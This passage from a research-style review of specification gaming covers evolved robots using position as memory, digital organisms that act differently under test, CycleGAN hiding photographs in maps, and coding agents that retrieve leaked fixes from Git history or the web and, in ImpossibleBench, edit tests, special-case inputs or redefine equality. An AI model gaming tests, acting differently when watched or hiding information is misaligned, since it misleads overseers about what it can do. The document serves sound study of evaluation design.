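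Estimates of information from small samples tend to be too high. Suppose six on-off neurons fire at random, so that all 64 patterns are equally likely. In 100 trials, their activity will appear to contain about half a bit of information about the lamp, because many patterns occur only once or twice. The experimenter can estimate this error by shuffling the lamp labels across trials and repeating the calculation.

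Examining neurons one at a time can also miss a memory completely. Suppose two neurons match after the left lamp lights and differ after the right lamp lights, and each is on half the time in both cases. Neither neuron alone contains any information about which lamp lit, but together they show it every time.

Tehrani-Saleh and Adami tested how much this matters for transfer entropy, a common measure of information flow between neurons:

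$$T_{X \to Y} = H(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t) - H(Y_{t+1} \mid Y_t, X_t)$$

Transfer entropy measures how much neuron $X$'s present state helps to predict neuron $Y$'s next state when $Y$'s present state is already known. Because the evolved networks consisted of known logic gates, Tehrani-Saleh and Adami could compare the transfer entropy between neurons with a map of which neurons influenced which.

| Task | Real influences detected | Average correct detections per network | Average false detections per network |
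|---|---|---|---|
| Motion detection | 69.8% | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| Sound localisation | 80.9% | 21.5 | 34.4 |

In both tasks, more than half of the apparent influences were false. The false-alarm rate was low (6.4% and 15.0% of the pairs with no influence), but a network has far more of these pairs than real influences. The recordings were also noise-free and covered every neuron, which are good conditions for the method. Transfer entropy can suggest which connections to test, but the tests are still needed.

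Researchers can extend such measures to the body and surroundings, treating them and the network as one system, as Williams and Beer (2010) did in *Information Dynamics of Evolved Agents* and as related studies have done. According to *Information theoretic analysis of computational models* (2021), Williams and colleagues studied agents evolved to compare objects in 2008 and found that the agents stored information in the environment. The 2021 paper also describes models of how a worm steers by salt concentration, which had very different network parameters but the same pattern of information flow. Tracing information flow can therefore reveal a shared mechanism that comparing weights would not.

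One task can also produce different mechanisms. Beer's talk abstract *Information and dynamics in brain body environment systems* (Max Planck Institute for Mathematics in the Sciences) describes a task in which an agent sees two falling objects in turn and must catch the second only if it is smaller than the first. Some agents evolved strategies that depended strongly on the body, while others evolved strategies that hardly depended on it. A diagnosis of the winner of one evolutionary run therefore may not apply to the winner of the next.

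### Testing a controller or changing its evolution

Randomising the order of trials after evolution shows whether the existing controller relied on that order. Randomising it during evolution instead produces different controllers, which cannot rely on it. That may be the better experiment, but it doesn't reveal how the earlier controller worked. The new controllers also need to be diagnosed, because they may have found another unintended way to pass, as some digital organisms did when their experimenter repaired a test.

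Testing a finished controller takes far less computing than evolving one, so there is little reason to skip the tests. In Carvalho and Nolfi's set-up, 2,000 generations with 20 offspring each take about 800,000 trials per run, counting only the offspring, and they ran each condition ten times. Their displacement tests took 2,400 trials. Analysing individual neurons also takes little computing, but it takes much more of a researcher's time, and the work may have to start again for each controller.

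Changing the conditions of evolution can also make the task harder in ways unrelated to the mechanism. Carvalho and Nolfi's narrow corridors and constant shoves lowered scores without producing a good internal memory. A low score after such a change therefore doesn't prove that the earlier controllers relied on the mechanism it blocked.

### Evolving a baseline first

An experimenter should first evolve a baseline controller that lacks the intended mechanism. This is a reactive network for a memory test, and a pair of agents with the signalling channel switched off for a communication test. For a test of synaptic plasticity, it is a network with fixed weights, evolved once with its activity cleared between trials and once with it kept, to measure what carried-over activation can achieve. The baseline should use the same evolutionary algorithm and the same number of generations and runs as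 the main experiment, so it roughly doubles the computation.

If a baseline controller without the mechanism passes the test, a pass by the full controller is no evidence for the mechanism, and the experimenter can fix the test before starting the main runs. If the baseline partly succeeds, the full controller has to beat the baseline's score rather than chance. In the double T-maze, the best reactive robot reached 71.7%, so a score of 70% by a robot with internal neurons would not have been evidence of memory.

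Aharonov-Barki and colleagues used two memoryless baselines: a hand-written algorithm and an agent trained by reinforcement learning for up to ten million iterations. Their evolved agents without position sensors did far better than both. This is good evidence that the agents used memory, but not proof, because evolution might have found a memoryless strategy that neither the programmers nor the training algorithm found. An evolved memoryless baseline has the same weakness to a lesser degree, because it comes from the same search method as the controller being tested.

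A full controller can clearly outperform the baseline for reasons other than the intended mechanism. In Carvalho and Nolfi's continuous robot, the internal neurons seem to have improved the steering rather than stored a memory of the lights.

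## What counts as specification gaming, and how the catalogues sort it

Moving a robot to the opposite wall can show that it used its own position to remember a light. Whether that counts as gaming the test depends on what the experimenter wanted and on how one defines specification gaming.

### Hacks, poor solutions and surprises

Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at DeepMind, published a list of specification gaming examples in April 2018. She called the category somewhat vague and reserved it for behaviour that is clearly a hack rather than just a suboptimal solution. A robot that takes a needlessly long route to its goal, for example, would not count.

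The 2020 definition by Krakovna and colleagues, quoted earlier, depends instead on whether the behaviour achieves the intended outcome. In one of their examples, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. The reward depended on the height of the red block's bottom face, so the arm flipped the block over. This definition doesn't require the hack to be clear. Krakovna and colleagues place unexpected solutions on a spectrum from the flipped block to Move 37, which surprised human experts when the program AlphaGo played the Go champion Lee Sedol. They know of no objective way to separate the two kinds of solution.

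*Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if it scores highly and developers or users did not intend it. The definition doesn't require the intended outcome to fail. Read literally, it might even cover AlphaGo's Move 37, which nobody had planned. Elsewhere the paper calls such actions "undesired", which is probably closer to the intended meaning.

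Whether an unplanned behaviour counts as specification gaming depends on its outcome, as two examples of robots choosing a direction of travel show. *Specification Gaming Examples*, the copy of Krakovna's list mentioned earlier, includes a robot vacuum cleaner whose owner rewarded speed and penalised hits on its bumper sensors. It learned to drive backwards, because it had no bumpers at the back. The original source is only a tweet, but if the story is true, the robot presumably went on hitting the furniture. The small round robots that evolved to drive with their six sensors in front also adopted a direction nobody had specified, but they did avoid collisions, so only the vacuum cleaner gamed its specification.

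### One robot, two specifications

The robot that follows a wall through the simple T-maze is harder to classify because the experiment has two specifications. The first is the navigation task, which consists of the maze, the light and a score for turning the correct way. Its intended outcome is a robot that reaches the goal. The second is the memory test, in which a high score on this task counts as evidence of internal memory. Its intended outcome is a controller with internal memory.

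The wall follower reaches the goal from varied starting positions, so it doesn't game the navigation task under either of Krakovna's criteria. An engineer who needed parcels delivered to whichever side had a light on could use it unchanged. But it passes the memory test without the internal memory that the test was for, so it games the experimenter's research question.

The experimenter chose the maze and the score to obtain a controller with memory, and Krakovna and colleagues count the choice of environment as part of the specification. In that sense, memory was an intended outcome of the evolutionary run, even though the score was the algorithm's only objective and the research question played no part in selection. Lehman and colleagues reason similarly when they describe the networks that followed the alternation of food and poison as having circumvented the research question.

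The two kinds of gaming need different fixes. If a controller games the task, it is no use as it stands, so the experimenter has to change the score or the environment. If it games only the research question, the experimenter can either change the maze or keep it and drop the claim about memory.

Krakovna and colleagues also note that finding a loophole is a good sign to someone developing learning algorithms, because the algorithm has found a new way to meet its objective, but a failure to someone who wants blocks stacked. They add that a better algorithm can make matters worse, since it may find an intricate unintended solution that a weaker one would miss. The food experiment had this problem, because following the alternation scored higher than learning would have.

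### The case for counting position as memory

A more radical view is that the wall follower doesn't game even the memory test, because it does remember. The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers gave the best-known argument for this kind of view in *The Extended Mind* (1998). In their example, Inga wants to visit a museum, recalls that it is on 53rd Street and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, looks up the address in a notebook he always carries and goes there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what biological memory does for Inga. They think a process that would count as cognitive inside the head should also count when it happens outside.

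Clark and Chalmers add conditions so that not every library book becomes part of someone's mind. Otto uses the notebook constantly, can consult it easily and trusts what he finds. He also accepted the information when he wrote it down, although they are less sure that this condition is necessary.

The wall follower's position meets the first three conditions in a simple way. The robot relies on its position in every trial, its sensors detect the nearby wall without a search, and it acts on those readings without checking them. A reactive robot can't accept or reject information, but its position at least carries information because the robot responded to the light earlier.

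Nolfi reached a similar conclusion through experiments. His work belongs to research on embodied cognition, which treats behaviour as the joint product of a nervous system, a body and an environment. If agents that are free to move regularly use their position to solve memory tasks, as Pezzulo and Nolfi claim, then external memory is a normal part of intelligent behaviour. People use it too, when they leave a letter by the door to remind themselves to post it. On this view, an experimenter who prevents a robot from using its position is disabling part of the system that remembers, not closing a loophole, and anyone surprised that the robot uses its position has too narrow a theory of memory.

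Critics such as Fred Adams and Kenneth Aizawa reply that an object doesn't become part of a cognitive process just because the process depends on it. The robot's position also seems a poor kind of memory, because it holds very little information, it works only in the corridor, and anyone who moves the robot can change what it stores. The first two weaknesses are differences of degree. The third proves little, since someone could also alter Otto's notebook, and an experimenter with access to a network can replace its neural activity just as easily.

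The argument is a good reason to use the word "memory" broadly, but it doesn't show whether the network retained anything after the light disappeared. A neuroscientist using the robot to model lasting activity in the prefrontal cortex needs to know that, and the wall follower is the wrong robot to study for that purpose. But it is a good answer for an experimenter who wants to know how an agent can cope with a delay. Whether it gamed the research question depends on which question the experimenter was asking.

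This defence doesn't apply to the networks that followed the alternation of food and poison, because they stored no information about which items were poisonous, either inside the network or outside it.

### When memory is the shortcut

In the T-maze, experimenters wanted controllers that used internal memory, but the controllers they evolved reacted to a wall. In *Sooner than Expected*, Schmickl, Zahadat and Hamann (2016) wanted the opposite, a controller that responded to its sensors, and they ruled out solutions that used extra memory instead.

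The Wankelmut task takes its name from a German word for fickleness. An agent moves along a row of cells whose quality rises from one end to the other. It senses the quality of the cells on either side and moves at most one cell per time step. It should climb until the quality reaches an upper threshold, descend until the quality reaches a lower one, and repeat. A few lines of code can do this perfectly with one bit of memory, which records whether the agent is climbing or descending.

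Because the row always has the same length, an agent could also sense the direction of the gradient once, at the start, and then make a memorised series of movements. Schmickl and colleagues describe this solution before they report any results. They declare it invalid, even though it could earn a perfect score, because it would fail on a gradient of another size. They also explain how to detect it, for example by changing the gradient's length or steepness.

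When the gradient always rose in the same direction, both a conventional recurrent network and a CTRNN soon evolved what looked like memorised trajectories, with very high scores. Reversing the gradient made the best controllers set off the wrong way and eventually stop oscillating. Their movements changed somewhat, so the sensors had some effect, but not the intended one.

Schmickl and colleagues then tested every controller on both gradients and tried other fitness functions. One of these rewarded the agent at every step for being in the right region. If $q$ is the quality of its cell, which runs from about −1 to 1, and $s$ is 1 while it should climb and −1 while it should descend, the score is

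$$R = \sum_t q_t\,s_t$$

This reward gives a correct agent almost nothing. If the thresholds lie at $-\theta$ and $\theta$, the negative amounts the agent earns in the first half of each climb or descent cancel the positive amounts it earns in the second half. But an agent that climbs to just below the upper threshold and stays there never triggers the switch, so it earns nearly $\theta$ at every remaining step.

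Both types of network evolved to do this, and both outscored the hand-written solution. Schmickl and colleagues call it a "cheap trick". It is gaming under all three definitions because the agent never alternates.

The researchers ran evolution 30 times for each combination of fitness function and network, and none of the fitness functions produced the intended behaviour. The conventional network was capable of that behaviour, since evolution reached an optimal solution when it started from a network they had designed by hand.

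The memorised trajectory is a less clear case than the cheap trick, because the agent did travel back and forth between the high and low regions on the gradient where it evolved. It counts as a failure only if the agent was also meant to work on other gradients or to use a particular mechanism, and Schmickl and colleagues had specified both. Experimenters who state their intention in advance can't later decide that an awkward solution was a cheat or that a lucky one was intended. But stating the intention didn't stop the shortcut from evolving, because selection still depended only on the score.

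### A collection of surprises

Lehman and colleagues gathered their cases by sending a call for anecdotes to mailing lists on digital evolution. The first version of their paper, from March 2018, contained 27 anecdotes chosen from over 90 submissions. The 2020 journal version has 32. Everyone behind a selected submission became a co-author, so the accounts are largely first-hand.

They collected surprises, meaning outcomes that differed significantly from what the experimenter expected, and gaming is only one source of surprise. They sorted the anecdotes into four classes:

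- Misspecified fitness functions, which the first version called "selection gone wild", are cases where the experimenter asked for something other than what they wanted. Sims's falling creatures belong here.
- Unintended debugging covers exploits of faults in software or hardware. In one case, a program for braking aircraft applied a force so large that the number overflowed, and the simulator recorded a force of zero.
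- Exceeded expectations are legitimate solutions that the experimenter had not considered or had thought impossible. A simulated six-legged robot that had to walk without touching the ground with its feet flipped over and walked on its elbows.
- Convergence with biology covers results that resemble nature, such as parasites that evolved among self-copying programs.

Some cases could fit more than one of these classes. In one experiment, researchers disabled a robot's gripper to see how the arm would move a box without it. The arm learned to hit the box in a way that forced the gripper open around it. Lehman and colleagues classify this as unintended debugging, but it resembles the case of the elbow-walker, which also used its body in a way nobody had foreseen.

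The table compares how the two catalogues treat the cases most relevant to memory, learning and communication.

| Case | How the information reached the agent or circuit | Class in Lehman and colleagues | In the copy of Krakovna's list |
|---|---|---|---|
| Networks that followed alternating food and poison | Order of trials | Misspecified fitness function | Yes |
| Organisms that behaved differently in a test | Inputs that never changed | Misspecified fitness function | Yes |
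| Robots that hid their light behind the food | Position and light | Exceeded expectations | No |
| Thompson's circuit | Apparently disconnected parts of a chip | Exceeded expectations | Yes |
| Step counter | A regular distance and an internal count | Exceeded expectations | No |
| Evolved radio | Signals from nearby computers | Not included | Yes |
| Wall follower in a T-maze | Position | Not included | No |

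### Organisms that behaved differently in a test

Charles Ofria studied how self-copying computer programs, known as digital organisms, adapt to high mutation rates. An organism could replicate faster by performing certain computational tasks. Ofria wanted to remove that advantage so he could study robustness to mutation separately.

He set the system to pause after every mutation, run the new organism alone in a separate test environment and measure how fast it copied itself. The system then deleted any mutant that copied itself faster than its parent. Replication rates should therefore have stopped improving. They stayed constant at first, but later began to rise.

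The test environment always supplied the same inputs, and the organisms had evolved to stop replicating when they received them. They therefore passed the test and then replicated quickly in the main environment. This resembles exploiting a fixed trial order, because the organisms used a constant feature of the test to detect that they were being tested.

Ofria then gave the test environment the same random distribution of inputs as the main one. This helped, but replication rates went on rising, because the organisms now performed the useful tasks only some of the time. Suppose an organism performs a task with probability $p$ and that its behaviour in the test and afterwards is independent. The chance that it holds back during the test and then gains the advantage outside is

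$$p(1-p)$$

This peaks at 25% when $p$ is one half. An organism that always performed the task would never pass, and one that never performed it would gain nothing.

Ofria finally fixed the problem by tracking replication rates along each line of descent and deleting any organism that would otherwise have out-replicated its ancestors. Both evolved strategies had depended on organisms behaving differently in a brief test than they did afterwards, and this fix did not rely on a separate test.

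This is clearly specification gaming, even though the organisms evolved without an explicit fitness function. The specification was a filter meant to prevent faster replication, but the organisms passed it and still replicated faster.

### A circuit, a radio and a step counter

Adrian Thompson evolved the connections of a real field-programmable gate array, a chip whose wiring a computer can reconfigure. The circuit had to distinguish a high-frequency square wave from a lower-frequency one. After 5,000 generations, it did so perfectly.

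Thompson then disabled the elements that weren't part of the main circuit, assuming they had no effect, but performance got worse. Lehman and colleagues attribute this to a subtle, unplanned electromagnetic coupling between elements with no wired connection. The circuit also relied on manufacturing peculiarities of that chip and worked only at the temperature of the laboratory, both of which stayed the same throughout its evolution.

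Krakovna's list includes the circuit as an example of gaming, while Lehman and colleagues count it as an unexpected but valid solution. Both verdicts are defensible, because the circuit did what Thompson had selected it to do but would have been useless to a manufacturer who wanted to copy it onto other chips. Thompson seems to have regarded its dependence on the chip's physics as a discovery, since he titled his paper *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*.

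Lehman and colleagues compare the circuit with a program that Babak Hodjat evolved to forward selected input signals. The program had fewer rules than the task seemed to require, so the researchers suspected a scoring fault and tested every possible case. It got them all right, and it needed fewer rules because it exploited the order in which the software evaluated them. Lehman and colleagues describe both results as offloading work onto surrounding conditions, much as Carvalho and Nolfi describe robots that use position as memory.

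Hodjat's check suggests a practical way to tell an odd solution from gaming by testing it under all the conditions the task was meant to cover. His program passes, as does the wall follower in an ordinary maze, but the networks that followed the alternation of food and poison fail. The check doesn't help when the score itself measures the wrong thing, as with Sims's falling creatures, which would score highly in every trial.

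The evolved radio comes from a 2002 paper by Jon Bird and Paul Layzell. According to its entry in *Specification Gaming Examples*, a genetic algorithm was supposed to configure a circuit as an oscillator, which generates a repeating signal. Instead, the circuit became a radio that picked up signals from nearby computers. Nobody had planned for the circuit to get its signal from the environment, and it would presumably have stopped working if someone had switched the computers off.

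An engineer who needs an oscillator would count this as gaming. Bird and Layzell drew a different lesson in *The Evolved Radio and its Implications for Modelling the Evolution of Novel Sensors*. A simulated robot can use only the sensors its designer provides, but a physical circuit can evolve a new one. An experimenter working with hardware therefore can't rule out a channel just by leaving out its sensor.

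Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. The organisms could sense whether a nutrient was underneath them and whether the trail turned left or right, but not where it ended. They gained fitness for covering more of the trail and lost some for stepping off it. The researchers expected the best organism to take one step too many, since only then could it detect that the trail had ended. In one run, an organism got a perfect score because it had evolved a step counter and stopped exactly at the end.

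Lehman and colleagues admire this solution as elegant, yet it resembles the networks that followed alternating food and poison. A fixed count helps only if some distance along the trail is the same across trials. Selection can then build that number into the genotype, while the organism keeps its running count internally. The rules of the Wankelmut task would probably disallow a solution that depended on a fixed distance.

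The difference is in the researchers' aims. The food experiment was about learning, and the networks that followed the alternation learned nothing about food. Grabowski and colleagues wanted organisms that could navigate a trail, and counting steps is a reasonable way to do that. If they had wanted organisms that could detect the end of any trail, the step counter would have been a shortcut.

### Krakovna's list and its limits

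Krakovna's list had 30 entries when it appeared in April 2018 and about 60 two years later. A copy stored in April 2024 has 62, and the newest original source it cites dates from 2021. The live list may have changed since then. In the copy, 14 entries credit Lehman and colleagues, and roughly two in five of all entries involve some form of evolution.

Krakovna compiled the list from earlier collections and from examples submitted through an online form, and she checked whether each fitted the definition. Some entries are not clearly hacks. One describes a simulated body that learned to run by hopping and diving, which could just be a strange way to run. Another describes a game-playing agent that made a key reappear, which may be an intended feature of the game, according to the entry.

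The list is good evidence that gaming happens in many kinds of system. It also makes it harder to dismiss any one case as a careless mistake that a better designer would have avoided. But neither catalogue can show how often gaming happens, because neither counts the experiments in which it didn't. Suppose $N$ experiments take place, a share $g$ of them involve gaming, researchers notice a share $d$ of those cases, and a share $r$ of the noticed cases reach the list. The number of entries is then

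$$K = N\,g\,d\,r$$

If researchers had run a hypothetical 100,000 experiments, the 62 entries could mean that gaming occurred in 1% of them, that researchers noticed half the cases, and that one in eight of the noticed cases reached the list. The entries could also mean that gaming occurred in 20% of the experiments, that researchers noticed a tenth of the cases, and that about 3% of those reached the list. The copy has almost no new entries after 2020, but this is no evidence that gaming became rarer, because people may just have submitted fewer examples.

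Researchers also notice a larger share of some types of gaming than of others. Anyone who watches a creature fall over can see that it isn't walking, but a robot that uses its position as memory looks like a success unless someone displaces it. This may be one reason neither catalogue includes such a robot. The entries also aren't independent, since Sims's creatures account for three of the 62 and a single game-playing program accounts for another three.

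Publication habits make the problem worse. Lehman and colleagues point out that papers usually report the final, successful experiment and leave out earlier failed versions. They suggest surveying researchers to find out how common surprises are, though a survey would still miss gaming that nobody had noticed.

Measuring how often models game their tasks requires a fixed set of tasks and a rule for recognising gaming in each. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues built eight such settings for language models. In one, a model acts as a customer service agent for simulated customers, some friendly and some belligerent, and should give every customer a link for rating the conversation. The measure of gaming is how much more often the model omits the link for belligerent customers than for friendly ones, with negative differences set to zero. The friendly customers serve as a baseline because a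 model might also omit the link by mistake.

Most evolutionary experiments already consist of repeated runs, but researchers often analyse only the best controller from one run. If they analysed the best controller from every run, they could report how often evolution arrived at an unintended solution.

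## The same routes in reinforcement learning and language-model agents

Reinforcement learning usually trains a single network instead of selecting from a population. The agent acts and receives a reward, and an algorithm adjusts the network's weights so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Like fitness, the reward depends only on behaviour. Developers also use reinforcement learning to train language models to write software, rewarding code that passes a set of tests. Reward hacking is researchers' term for cases where a system trained or prompted to maximise a reward or test score games its specification.

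These agents can get information by the same routes as evolved controllers, and sometimes the test itself gives the answer away.

### Paths that take the place of weights

*Artifacts as Memory Beyond the Agent Boundary* tests whether learning agents use visible traces as memory. The agents move around a 13-by-13 grid, see at most the nine cells around them and get a reward at the goal. They are reactive, meaning they act only on what they currently see, so "memory" here means the number of adjustable weights they have for storing what they learn.

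The simplest agents collected more reward with 16 weights per action and the shortest path drawn on the grid than with 64 weights and no path. Without a path, they needed at least 256 weights per action to reach the goal.

But the experimenters drew that path, so it guided the agent rather than recording the agent's own movements. Even landmarks, which recorded no movements at all, helped in some comparisons. The experiment in which the agent left a fading trail as it moved is closer to the case of a robot that stores information in its own position. The trail made a significant difference at only one size, 256 weights, and the more complex type of agent failed to learn the task. There is therefore good evidence that visible paths reduce what an agent has to learn, but weak evidence that agents make use of their own trails. Unlike a robot in the T-maze, none of these agents had to remember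 a cue from the current trial.

### Short-sighted learners that invest in the future

Evolution scores a controller over its whole life, so it can favour an action in one trial that raises the score in the next. Designers of learning algorithms sometimes want to prevent this. A news recommender, for example, should predict what its readers will click on, but it could also score well by making its readers easier to predict. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studies when learners do this.

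One safeguard is to make the learner short-sighted, so that it considers only its immediate reward. Krueger and colleagues tested this safeguard with a game in which an agent either cooperates or defects, and its previous action affects its current reward:

$$R_t = [a_{t-1} = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}\,[a_t = \text{cooperate}] - \tfrac{1}{2}$$

Each bracket is 1 if the statement inside is true and 0 otherwise. Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by one point at the next step. An agent that always cooperates averages 0 per step, and one that always defects averages −½. A short-sighted learner should still defect, because it treats each step as a separate episode.

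Ordinary short-sighted learners almost always defected. The researchers then added population-based training, which runs several learners in parallel. After a fixed number of steps, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and randomly changes the copies' learning settings. With large populations, many learners cooperated, although neither the reward nor their own learning rule had changed. This outer loop is a small evolutionary algorithm that compared learners by their reward on the last step before selection. A learner that cooperated on that step had usually cooperated on the step before, so it tended to outscore the defectors.

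Krueger and colleagues identified two possible causes and found that either was enough to produce cooperation. The first is that the outer loop may optimise over a longer period than the learner does. When they replaced population-based training with an algorithm that added up rewards over several steps, the learners also cooperated, but not when the algorithm counted only one step. The second is the correlation between successive actions. An agent that tends to repeat its actions cooperates mostly after it has just cooperated, which makes cooperating look better than it is. Q-learning, a standard algorithm, has no outer loop, yet in three of five runs it settled on cooperating 80–90% of the time.

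Their remedy, context swapping, moves the learners between copies of the environment. With $N$ learners and $N$ copies, learner $i$ spends step $t$ in copy $(i + t) \bmod N$. If learner $i$ cooperates, the next learner to enter that copy collects the extra point. Resetting a robot's position between trials erases the trace, while context swapping leaves it in place and gives the benefit to a competitor.

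Context swapping brought cooperation down to nearly the ordinary level, though cooperation still reached 20% with ten learners and selection after every step. It did not work well in a more realistic simulation of a news recommender. In that simulation, population-based training improved accuracy faster than ordinary training but also changed the readers' interests more. Among recommenders less than 60% accurate, population-based training changed interests less than ordinary training did, so only the stronger learners seem to have exploited the effect.

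Recurrent meta-reinforcement learning deliberately uses a similar pair of loops to produce networks that adapt quickly. In both cases, adding an outer loop can change what the inner learner does without changing its reward.

### Photographs hidden in maps

CycleGAN is a method for translating images from one style to another. Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017), in *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, trained it on about 1,000 aerial photographs and 1,000 maps. Network $F$ turns a photograph into a map, and network $G$ turns a map into a photograph. Training favours maps that look real and penalises the difference between a photograph $x$ and its reconstruction $G(F(x))$.

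The reconstruction requirement amounts to a communication test, with $F$ as the sender and $G$ as the receiver. The map's visible content was supposed to carry the information. But $G$ exactly reproduced a pattern of black dots on a white roof that the map showed as plain grey. $F$ had encoded the details in faint variations between neighbouring pixels.

Chu and colleagues showed this by jamming the channel. They added noise $z$ to the map and measured the average change in the reconstruction:

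$$V = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert G(F(x) + z) - G(F(x)) \rVert_1$$

Noise of about three brightness levels out of 256, too little to see, did nearly the maximum damage. Saving the map as a compressed JPEG also destroyed the reconstruction. Noise that varied slowly across the image did little damage, so most of the information about the photograph was in the map's fine detail.

They also copied parts of the signal. They edited a tree into the photograph in two places and recorded how each edit changed the map. When they added both changes to the original map, $G$ drew both trees. Adding one change to an unrelated map did not reliably produce a tree, so the code depended on the rest of the image.

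This solution is less surprising given what the training demanded. Many photographs, with different trees and roof colours, correspond to the same map. A map without hidden information can't distinguish them, so a near-perfect reconstruction is a sign that the map contains some. The receiver, $G$, also adapted to the sender during training, so that ever fainter changes to a map were enough to make it produce a chosen photograph.

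Chu and colleagues suggested adding a fourth colour channel to the map to hold the extra information. *Recent Advances of Image Steganography with Generative Adversarial Networks* (2019) describes a scheme that uses CycleGAN's hidden channel to conceal data deliberately. In August 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI models, reported that supposedly isolated language-model agents had also exchanged messages through unplanned channels.

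### Answers left in the repository

Researchers build coding benchmarks such as SWE-bench from bugs that programmers have already fixed. They copy a project's repository and return it to the commit, or saved version, just before the fix. They then give an agent the bug report and run hidden tests on its solution. But Git, the program that stores the versions, doesn't delete the later commits. Unless the researchers remove them, the agent may find the fix with an ordinary command such as `git log --all`. A robot in the T-maze would have the same advantage if the experimenter accidentally left a trail of markers leading to the correct arm.

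According to *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), future commits leaked first in SWE-bench and later in SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark. The AI developer Poolside found the same fault in Multi-SWE-bench and, to a lesser extent, in SWE-bench Multilingual. One agent described in Poolside's *Through the looking glass of benchmark hacking* searched the commit history for changes that "might give us a reference implementation".

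Two groups ran the same models on SWE-Bench Pro with and without such leaks to measure how much the leaks raise scores. Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026), in *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, removed only the future history. Jain, in *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains*, removed the history and blocked most internet access.

| Study | Model | Fall in score without the leaks (percentage points) |
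|---|---|---|
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Opus 4.6 | 6.9 |
| Gupta and colleagues | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Gupta and colleagues | GPT-5.4 | 3.3 |
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.6 | Under 1 |
| Jain | Claude Opus 4.8 (maximum effort) | 14.1 |
| Jain | Composer 2.5 | 20.7 |

The studies' results for Opus 4.6 differ, even though Jain blocked more. The instructions may explain this. Gupta and colleagues encouraged Claude models to make at least 50 tool calls, which could have led the models to explore the commit history. When the researchers explicitly told two Qwen models to inspect it, the leaked commits raised scores by 17 and 21 points.

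Jain works at Cursor, the company that makes Composer, and reports the largest fall for the company's own model. He also had a language model audit 731 runs by Opus 4.8. It classified 63% of the successful runs as having retrieved the fix, mostly from the web, instead of deriving it. Opus 4.8 scored 87.1%, so retrieved fixes accounted for about 55 points, but blocking the leaks lowered the score by only 14. If the block didn't affect the other tasks, Opus 4.8 could solve roughly three quarters of the tasks on which it had looked up the answer without the leaks. So an agent that takes a shortcut may still have the ability the test was meant to measure, just as the best recurrent robot in the double T-maze used its position but also had an internal record.

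The same leaks occur in training, where they can teach a model to look for answers. *MiMo-V2-Flash Technical Report* (2026) describes a model that tended to earn its reward by looking at future commits when trained on uncleaned repositories. *Avalon-M1* (2026) reports an audit of a collection of training environments, which found 60 that gave the model some form of the reference solution, most often in error messages or other feedback. In 519 of 2,698 coding tasks from one source, the finished code was still on the repository's main branch.

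Removing the history doesn't always end the problem. In one audit in *Avalon-M1*, after the developers had cleaned the history, the agent still downloaded the repository or the fix from GitHub in 24 of 66 sessions. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes new forms of reward hacking that emerged late in training, such as reconnecting the local repository to GitHub. The model's developers then blocked every command that combined a repository link with a network tool, and found no more hacking when they inspected the runs.

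Agents do not always benefit from access to the answer. The model in *SWE-Master* (2026) trained with lookups in the Git history blocked, and its score fell slightly when the restrictions on Git were later lifted. Its developers think it had never learned to exploit the history.

Whether looking up the fix counts as cheating depends on the task. *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026) describes an agent that searched the history for a bug's number and found the original fix. The paper argues that a developer would do the same, so the fault lies with the benchmark. This defence is reasonable if the agent's job is to repair the program and nobody has told it to ignore the history. In that case the agent, like the wall follower, completes the task but avoids the research question of whether it can work out a repair for itself.

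### Searching where there is nothing to find

A high score on a leaky benchmark shows that a model can benefit from a leaked answer. *Coding or Cheating?* (Gui, 2026) tested whether models would look for one even with the future commits removed and the network blocked. The agents could read the files but not change them, and had three attempts at each of 20 difficult tasks from three large projects.

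All eight models in the main comparison still searched for the answer in some tasks. They looked for later versions on the internet, inspected Git's internal storage or scanned the rest of the disk. Gui saw attempts in 18 of the 20 tasks, and more models tended to search in the harder ones. Of the ten tasks from the FFmpeg and LLVM projects, MiniMax M3.1 Flash searched in nine and Kimi K2.7 Code in one, a build problem for which checking the installed packages was ordinary engineering.

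Gui calls the behaviour a shortcut that the models learned in training environments with leaks. The reports from developers make this plausible. The models would then resemble the evolved foragers with a position sensor, which kept grazing in the old corner after the experimenters moved the food. But Gui didn't train any models, so the study can't show that leaks caused the behaviour. The counts may also be too high, because an agent might list the installed libraries only to understand a program.

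Claude Opus 4.8, which Gui ran separately for comparison, made no clear attempt to find the answer. Gui concludes that recent Claude models no longer have this problem, but in Jain's audit Opus 4.8 looked up the fix on the web in 57% of runs and extracted it from the Git history in 9%. Gui's agents could only read and plan, while Jain's had web access and could change the code. Jain also notes that instructions to keep working without stopping led to more attempts. A cheating rate measured in one set-up may therefore not apply to the same model in another.

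### Tests that no honest program can pass

It is often hard to tell whether an agent passed a test honestly. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025), in *ImpossibleBench*, avoided this problem by making honest passes impossible. They took tasks from two coding benchmarks, SWE-bench and LiveCodeBench, and altered the tests to contradict the written instructions. If the instructions imply that a function should return 4 for the input 2, the altered test might require 5. In a "conflicting" version, the tests require both 4 and 5 for that input.

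The agents could read and edit the tests, but had instructions not to change them and to stop if they found a flaw. Any pass therefore meant that the agent had violated its instructions. For SWE-bench, the researchers discarded altered tests that either the original fix or the unrepaired program could pass.

GPT-5 passed 76% of the SWE-bench tasks with one altered value and 54% of those with conflicting tests. On LiveCodeBench, where each task is a single short program, it passed only 2.9% of the tasks with one altered value. The agents cheated in four ways:

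- They edited the tests despite the instruction not to.
- They recognised the test's input and returned the answer it wanted.
- They redefined the equality operator so that every comparison succeeded.
- They recorded extra information, such as how many times the test had called a function, and changed the answer accordingly.

The last method lets a program return 4 on one call and 5 on another for the same input. The program uses information from an earlier call, as an evolved controller can use activity from an earlier trial.

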